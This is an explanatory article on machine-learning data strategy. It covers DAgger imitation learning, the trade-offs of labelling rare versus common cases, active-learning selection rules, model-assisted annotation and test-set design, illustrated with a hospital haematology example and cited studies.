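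The proof assumes that the model can represent the expert's behaviour exactly, that it uses the same rule at every step and that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. The racing game probably violated the first assumption, since its model was a simple linear formula. Doctors who disagree violate the last one, and Foster and colleagues show that the total error can then still grow with the square of T.

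A recent experiment with language models suggests that DAgger's remedy is still useful. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to fix software faults, a task that takes many steps of searching, editing and testing. A larger model served as the expert. The small model and the expert took turns at random, with the expert acting less often as training went on. The expert's choice was the label at every step. The table shows the share of 466 test problems that each model solved.

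| Model | Before training | Ordinary imitation | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 11.2% | 22.9% | 27.3% |
| 8 billion parameters | 7.7% | 23.4% | 29.8% |

The 4-billion-parameter model's 4.4-point lead over ordinary imitation could be due to chance, if we treat the two scores as independent. The larger model's 6.4-point lead is stronger evidence. In a separate test on 100 problems, ordinary imitation scored 20% and then 19% as more of the expert's own work was added, while DAgger reached 26%.

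Under ordinary imitation, the 4-billion-parameter model's choices in situations it had reached by itself first moved closer to the expert's, then further away as training continued. Under DAgger, they stayed close. This supports the explanation that the expert's own work doesn't cover the situations a learner gets into.

DAgger cannot help a model that is unable to do the task at all. In *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026), accuracy on two animal-tracking tasks was 0% both before and after DAgger. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of the tasks rather than to compounding errors. That is plausible, but the researchers collected only 50 new cases for each task, so more rounds might have helped.

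The main obstacle for a hospital is the expert's time. *The Blindfolded Controller* (2026) notes that DAgger needs an expert who can choose an action in any situation, whereas ordinary imitation needs only recordings. Fifteen rounds, each covering ten visits by each of 20 patients, would require 3,000 judgements, or 50 hours at a minute per judgement. The model would also have to make its mistakes on simulated patients. Even then, the haematologist might not know whether a decision was wrong until later results arrived. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) raises this difficulty for language models that work through long tasks.

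### Should a developer worry about rare cases?

Each common type has 90 times as many patients as a rare one, so a small loss of accuracy on common types can lower overall accuracy more than a large gain on rare types raises it. If the hospital's accuracy on a single common type fell from 98% to 90%, overall accuracy would drop by 0.72 points, more than labelling ten more rare types would add.

This argument holds if the mix of cases is stable and all mistakes are equally serious. A system that sorts old records for billing might meet both conditions. Its owner should then prefer the model that gets 98% of common cases and 42% of rare ones right over the steadier model, because the first makes slightly fewer mistakes in total.

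The choice is sensitive to both conditions, though. The steadier model is better once rare cases exceed about 13% of the total, or once a mistake on a rare case does about 1.3 times as much harm as one on a common case. Both conditions would probably fail for a model that detects collapsed lungs in an emergency department, where most patients have not yet had a drain and a missed diagnosis can be fatal. A model's success can also change the mix of cases it receives. If doctors handle routine patients themselves and consult the model only about puzzling ones, it will get far more rare cases than its test contained.

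A second argument for concentrating on common cases is that labels for rare cases are less trustworthy. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, at least half of a common type's 18 labels will be wrong only about once in 50,000 times, while a rare type's only label will be wrong once in ten. A developer also can't easily tell a mistake from an unusual but correct case. In their survey of memorisation, Li and colleagues criticise existing theories for treating the two alike, and warn that methods which stop a model from memorising errors also discard valid rare cases.

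But an unreliable label can still be much better than none. Suppose a model reaches 98% accuracy on a rare type with a correct label, zero with a wrong one, and 30% with no label. The label would have to be wrong more than about 69% of the time for the model to do better without it.

Labels for rare cases can be more reliable than labels for common ones. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined three problems in a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". The labels were least reliable for the most common problem, degenerative joint disease, where only 60% of the X-rays were marked abnormal. For the rarest, metal implants, the figure was 85%. The model also did best on implants, with an AUC of 0.98 compared with 0.76 for joint disease. Implants are easy to see, and the researchers suspect that radiologists often leave minor findings such as worn joints out of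 their reports. A hospital would therefore have to check label quality separately for each type of case, because frequency is a poor guide to it.

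## Where should the next expert label go?

Once each common type of case has a few labels, the next label should usually go to an ordinary example of a type that has none. These cases are hard to find because the hospital doesn't know a patient's diagnosis until the haematologist makes it. If a single label teaches the model little about a rare type, labelling patients as they arrive can give a better average score.

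### Five rules

In active learning, a model helps choose which cases an expert labels. The hospital has a pool of undiagnosed records. The haematologist labels a few, the hospital trains a model on them, and the model's output helps pick the next few.

| Rule | How the hospital picks the next patient | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Take a record at random | Most rare types get no label |
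| Equal numbers | Guess each patient's type and take one from the type with the fewest labels | The guesses are wrong, or many of the types are nearly identical |
| Uncertainty | Take the patient whose two most probable diagnoses are closest in probability | The model has few labels, or is confidently wrong about a type it has never met |
| Diversity | Take the patient least like those already labelled | The odd records are mostly faulty ones |
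| Expected harm | For each type, multiply its share of patients, the fall in error from one more label and the harm of an error, then take a patient from the highest-scoring type | The hospital has to guess all three numbers |

Choosing patients to label at random is more useful than it looks, because it lets us estimate the share of future patients whose type has no label yet. The estimate is the share of existing labels that are the only one of their type. With ten common and 100 rare types, 200 random labels should include about 16 such labels, or 8%, and the unlabelled types do make up about 8% of patients.

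More elaborate rules don't always beat random choice. The review *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) cites several failures, including a diversity rule that needed as many labels as random choice. It also recommends repeating the random runs, since their results have differed by up to 13% between studies with the same data and settings. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares random choice with selecting preference pairs partly by a language model's uncertainty, and concludes that random choice is hard to beat.

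Choosing equal numbers of each type requires a guess at each patient's type. *Exploring Active Learning for Semiconductor Defect Segmentation* (2025) takes the guesses from the current model and scores each case as e^(−p), where p is the share of the pool with the same predicted label. In the hospital, a rare type would score 0.999 and a common one 0.914, which is only a weak preference for the rare type. The score would also miss the types that most need a label, because a model trained only on the hospital's labels can't predict a diagnosis that none of them contains. Balancing helps when the classes are few and known. In *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors* (2026), removing the weights that favour rare classes lowered balanced accuracy from 51.0% to 47.8% on questions in six classes.

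In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, Uy (2026) tested the uncertainty rule on three public two-class datasets. A simple model started with 20 labels and chose more, five at a time, up to 120. Over 100 repetitions, its average balanced accuracy was 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points higher than with random choice. Cases that confuse a model may also confuse experts, so Uy simulated labelling errors that were more likely on hard cases. On one dataset, these errors cut the rule's lead by about a point more than randomly placed errors did. The other two datasets showed no such effect, and the average lead remained even with 30% of labels wrong.

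One of Uy's results shows that balanced accuracy can favour the worse rule for choosing labels when one kind of error does more harm than another. The task was to separate gamma rays from background events in telescope data, where a false detection does more harm than a missed gamma ray. With 120 labels, the uncertainty rule raised balanced accuracy by 1.1 points over random choice. But when the model could let through only 1% of background events, the share of gamma rays it detected was 3.2 points lower than with random choice, and 9.2 points lower when it could let through 10%.

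### Typical cases first, unusual cases later

Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, argue that small and large label budgets need opposite rules. In their theory, a share p of cases is easy to learn and the rest are hard. With m₁ labels on easy cases and m₂ on hard ones, the total error is

p · E(m₁) + (1 − p) · E(αm₂)

E is a function that falls as labels increase, and a small α means that each hard label teaches less. Their example uses E(m) = e^(−m), p = 0.8 and α = 0.1. Compared with labelling m random cases, it then pays to shift labels towards easy cases as long as

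0.8 · e^(−0.8m) > 0.02 · e^(−0.02m)

which holds while m is below about 4.7, in the theory's arbitrary units. At the start, a label on an easy case reduces the error 40 times as much as one on a hard case. By the switching point, the error on easy cases is down to about 2%, while on hard cases it is still about 91%, so there is little left to gain from easy ones.

Their selection method for small budgets, TypiClust, has three steps:

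1. Train a network on the unlabelled pool so that it represents similar cases by similar numbers.
2. Divide the pool into as many clusters as there will be labels, counting old and new ones.
3. From each of the largest clusters without a label, pick the most typical case, the one with the smallest average distance to its 20 nearest neighbours.

With one to ten new labels per class in each round, TypiClust clearly beat random choice on several photo datasets, while the other rules did about as well as random or worse. Choosing the least typical case in each cluster worked badly, and so did choosing typical cases without clustering, which selected near-duplicates.

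Labelling uncertain cases is a poor choice early on, even when the uncertainty estimates are good. Hacohen and colleagues tested whether the uncertainty rule failed only because a model with few labels misjudges its own uncertainty. They took the uncertainty from a network trained on the whole labelled dataset instead, and the rule worked even worse. Uy's models did benefit from uncertain cases, but they were simple and started with about ten labels per class, so they were probably past this early stage.

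Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, found the same switch when choosing which labelled examples to keep for training. It was better to keep the easiest examples when data was scarce and the hardest when it was plentiful. They explain that easy examples teach the rough outline of the task, which a model needs before it can learn from the exceptions. On ImageNet, selecting examples by any of the difficulty measures they tried worsened the imbalance between classes, so they had to rebalance the classes to maintain performance.

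The switch comes at different budgets for different tasks. Machnio, Nielsen and Ghazi (2026), in *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning*, describe three phases, in which it is best to label typical cases, then cases that give broad coverage, then uncertain cases. On a dataset with 100 classes, the first phase lasted until about 5,000 labels, or 50 per class, and the second until about 25,000. Both switches came earlier with pretraining. The hospital has 200 labels for 110 types, fewer than two each, so it is probably in the first phase unless pretraining has already taught the model most of what it needs. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) proposes a way to find out before committing the budget, by comparing a rule that picks typical cases and a rule that picks unusual ones against random choice.

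### Typical cases of rare types

Preferring typical cases is compatible with labelling the tail, because a case can be typical of a rare type, such as a textbook case of a rare leukaemia. A patient with both iron deficiency and an infection is an unusual case of a common type. When labels are few, the hospital should choose the leukaemia patient, whose diagnosis is also less likely to be wrong.

Some conflict remains over which cases to label first. In Hacohen and colleagues' theory, the first labels should go to the easy cases, which can be the common ones. By the square-root rule of thumb used earlier, the fourth label for a common type adds about 0.06 points to overall accuracy and the fifth adds 0.04. A first label that raises accuracy on a rare type from 30% to 80% adds 0.05 points. So the hospital should label about four patients of each common type before turning to the rare ones.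 If a mistake on the rare type does ten times as much harm, its first label is worth more than a common type's second.

TypiClust would not find most of the rare types by itself. In a pool of 10,000 records divided into 200 clusters, the average cluster has 50 patients, while a rare type has about ten. Many rare types would therefore end up inside clusters of more common types, and TypiClust selects from the largest clusters first. It beat the other rules on an imbalanced set of photographs when labels were few, but that set had only ten classes.

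### Moving half the labels to rare types

Suppose the haematologist labels ten patients of each common type and one of each rare type, again 200 in total. Suppose also that accuracy is 96% on common types and 80% on rare ones. Then:

overall accuracy = 0.90 × 96% + 0.10 × 80% ≈ 94%

If rare cases rise to 40% of patients, it is 0.60 × 96% + 0.40 × 80%, or about 90%.

The table compares this plan with the earlier one of labelling patients as they arrive. The earlier plan gives 98% accuracy on common types and covers about 18 rare types. As before, accuracy on a rare type without a label is 30%. Each row assumes a different benefit from one label.

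| Accuracy on a rare type with one label | As they arrive, 10% rare | Half on rare types, 10% rare | As they arrive, 40% rare | Half on rare types, 40% rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92.1% | 94.4% | 74.4% | 89.6% |
| 50% | 91.6% | 91.4% | 72.3% | 77.6% |
| 35% | 91.3% | 89.9% | 71.2% | 71.6% |

With the current mix of patients, the new plan is better only if one label raises accuracy on its type above about 52%. If rare cases reach 40% of patients, a rise to 34% is enough. The plan is therefore partly insurance against a change in the mix.

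Sometimes a type needs several labels before the model learns anything about it. If three labels bring accuracy on a type to 80% and fewer have no effect, 100 labels can cover only 33 rare types. With the current mix, overall accuracy is then about 91% under both plans, so the hospital would gain only if the mix changed or if it chose the 33 most dangerous diseases.

The calculation also assumes that the hospital can find a patient with each rare type. If patients arrive at random, about 5,200 will pass through on average before all 100 rare types have appeared. The haematologist can't examine them all, so the hospital would have to search its archive for unusual test results or later diagnoses. If only 50 of the 100 labels reach a new rare type and the model learns nothing from the rest, overall accuracy is about 92% with the current mix, no better than labelling patients as they arrive.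 When rare cases reach 40%, searching for rare types still gives about 80% accuracy, compared with 74% for labelling patients as they arrive.

### Changing the rule during training

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is More in the Long Tail*, combined several of these rules to train a model that outlines organs and bones on 3D scans. Each of 70,351 training candidates paired a scan with one of 108 structures. The method, SASS, changes its rule as training proceeds:

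1. At first it favours small structures and those with few labels so far, and ignores the model's own signals.
2. Once the model passes a set score on validation data, SASS also favours scans that would change the model most. It estimates this without labels, by comparing the current model with an earlier version. Structures on which the model does badly in validation get extra priority.
3. Later, the model's signal counts for 70% of the score, and the other two considerations keep the rest.

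With labels for 40% of the candidates, SASS reached an average overlap score of 0.688, where 1 is perfect. Training on all the candidates gave 0.700, so SASS kept 98.3% of full performance. Labelling the same number at random kept 88%, and the best of the other methods kept 94%. On the 18 hardest structures, SASS scored 0.622 and full training scored 0.610. Du and colleagues had picked those 18 because the fully trained model did badly on them, which biases the comparison slightly against that model.

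The 40% budget comes to 28,000 labels, but this excludes the 15,003 labels in the validation set that guided the selection. Together they are about half of all the labels outside the final test. The labelling was also simulated, since outlines for every scan already existed.

Unlike the hospital, SASS also had the name of the structure in each candidate before anyone outlined it, so it could balance the structures directly. Du and colleagues still had to cap the share of ribs and vertebrae. Each rib counted as a separate type, and without a cap, ribs and vertebrae took more than 80% of the budget. A hospital that listed 30 nearly identical subtypes of one disease could waste its labels in the same way.

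### Sharing the work with a model

The hospital could have a model label the easy cases and leave the rest to the haematologist. *Selective Annotation via Data Allocation* (2024) proposed an early version of this, called SANT. One score estimates how much a label would teach the model. A second network, trained on cases that experts have already labelled, estimates how likely the model is to get the case wrong. SANT multiplies the two, with more weight on the first score early on, and sends the highest-scoring cases to the expert. It improved label quality over the best method that considered only what the model would learn, by an average of 0.5% on film reviews, 4.9% on filling gaps in a knowledge database and 4.5% on tagging scientific papers.

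Later work shows that a model's labels can be much less reliable in some regions of the data than in others. In *Where LLM Annotators Fail*, Thapaliya, Huang and Zhang (2026) used GPT-3.5, now an old model, to sort research papers by field. It labelled 64.7% of the database papers correctly, but its accuracy ranged from 81.0% in one cluster of similar papers to 21.6% in another. They also cite earlier work in which such labels were most accurate near the centre of a cluster, where the typical cases are.

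The CANE method estimates reliability without expert labels by checking how often the model gives similar cases the same label. The estimate can fail when the model makes the same mistake throughout a cluster. If it called every patient with a rare leukaemia "B12 deficient", the labels would agree perfectly. The haematologist should therefore check some of the model's labels in every cluster. If 30 random checks in a cluster find no mistakes, the true error rate there could still be nearly 10%.

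### A second opinion or a new patient?

The same budget can buy one label each for many cases or several each for fewer. Tschirschwitz, Benz and colleagues (2023), in *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?*, compared these options on chest X-rays, where radiologists often disagreed about abnormalities, and on historical documents, where annotators mostly agreed. Models trained on 15,000 X-rays labelled once scored 13.4 out of 100, compared with 13.5 for 7,500 labelled twice and 13.4 for 5,000 labelled three times. For the documents, models scored 42.7 when trained on 1,922 pages labelled once and 41.1 when trained on half as many labelled twice.

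Who did the labelling seemed to matter more. The researchers divided the document annotators into four groups and left out one group at a time. The best score, 44.1, came from leaving out the group that had supplied 38% of the annotations.

When some rare types have no labels, labelling a new patient with one of them raises expected accuracy far more than getting another opinion on a patient already labelled. Suppose again that each diagnosis has a 10% chance of being wrong and that a wrong label reduces accuracy on its type to zero. A first label then raises expected accuracy on a rare type from 30% to 0.9 × 80% = 72%, a gain of 42 points. If two more haematologists diagnose the same patient independently and the majority decides, the label is right 97.2% of the time and expected accuracy rises to 78%, a gain of about 3 points for each extra opinion.

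Detailed labels also take more time. According to *Full or Weak annotations?* (Gamazo Tejero, Zinkernagel and colleagues, 2023), outlining what a picture shows takes about 100 times as long as naming it. The paper's method spends the labelling budget in instalments. After each one, it trains models on different mixes of the labels collected so far, estimates how much each kind of label helps, and uses those estimates to choose the next mix. The results came close to those of the best fixed mix, which nobody can know in advance. The hospital could use the same approach to divide the haematologist's time between one-line diagnoses and full reports.

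### Keeping labels for testing

The hospital should set aside two test sets before it chooses any training cases. One is a random sample of patients, which measures average performance. The other contains one case of each rare type.

With 100 patients in each set, and the accuracies of 96% and 80% assumed earlier, the random sample measures overall accuracy to within about 4.5 points. It contains only about ten rare cases, too few to measure accuracy on them, but the rare set does that to within 8 points. The two sets together also give the accuracy for any future share s of rare cases:

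accuracy = (1 − s) × accuracy on common cases + s × accuracy on rare cases

For s = 40%, this gives about 90%, with a margin of error of 4 points. In the example all rare types are equally common. If they weren't, the hospital would have to weight the rare cases by how often each type occurs.

Neither set should influence which patients the haematologist labels next. If the hospital collected more labels for the diseases the model got wrong in the test, the test score would rise faster than accuracy on diseases the test doesn't cover. Du and colleagues avoided this by using one set of 15,003 labels to guide the selection and keeping another 15,003 for the final test. A hospital doesn't have enough labels to do that, but it can guide the selection by cross-validation on its training labels. This works only for common diseases, because when a rare disease has a single label, holding it out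 leaves the model with none to learn from.

Cases chosen for labelling by a selection rule can't serve as the test set. Patients picked because the model is uncertain about them are harder than average, so the score would be too low. Rare cases that the model flagged would probably make the score too high, because the test would leave out the ones it missed. It is safer to find rare test cases through diagnoses that later tests or treatment confirmed. The hospital needs one patient with each rare disease for testing and a different one for training. Finding them all by random selection would take more than 7,000 patients on average.

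Second opinions are more valuable in the test sets than in training, because in training a common type's other labels can outweigh a mistake. Tschirschwitz and colleagues had five experts label each of their 200 new test images. The hospital could start by having a second haematologist label the rare set, and have the two discuss the cases they disagree on.
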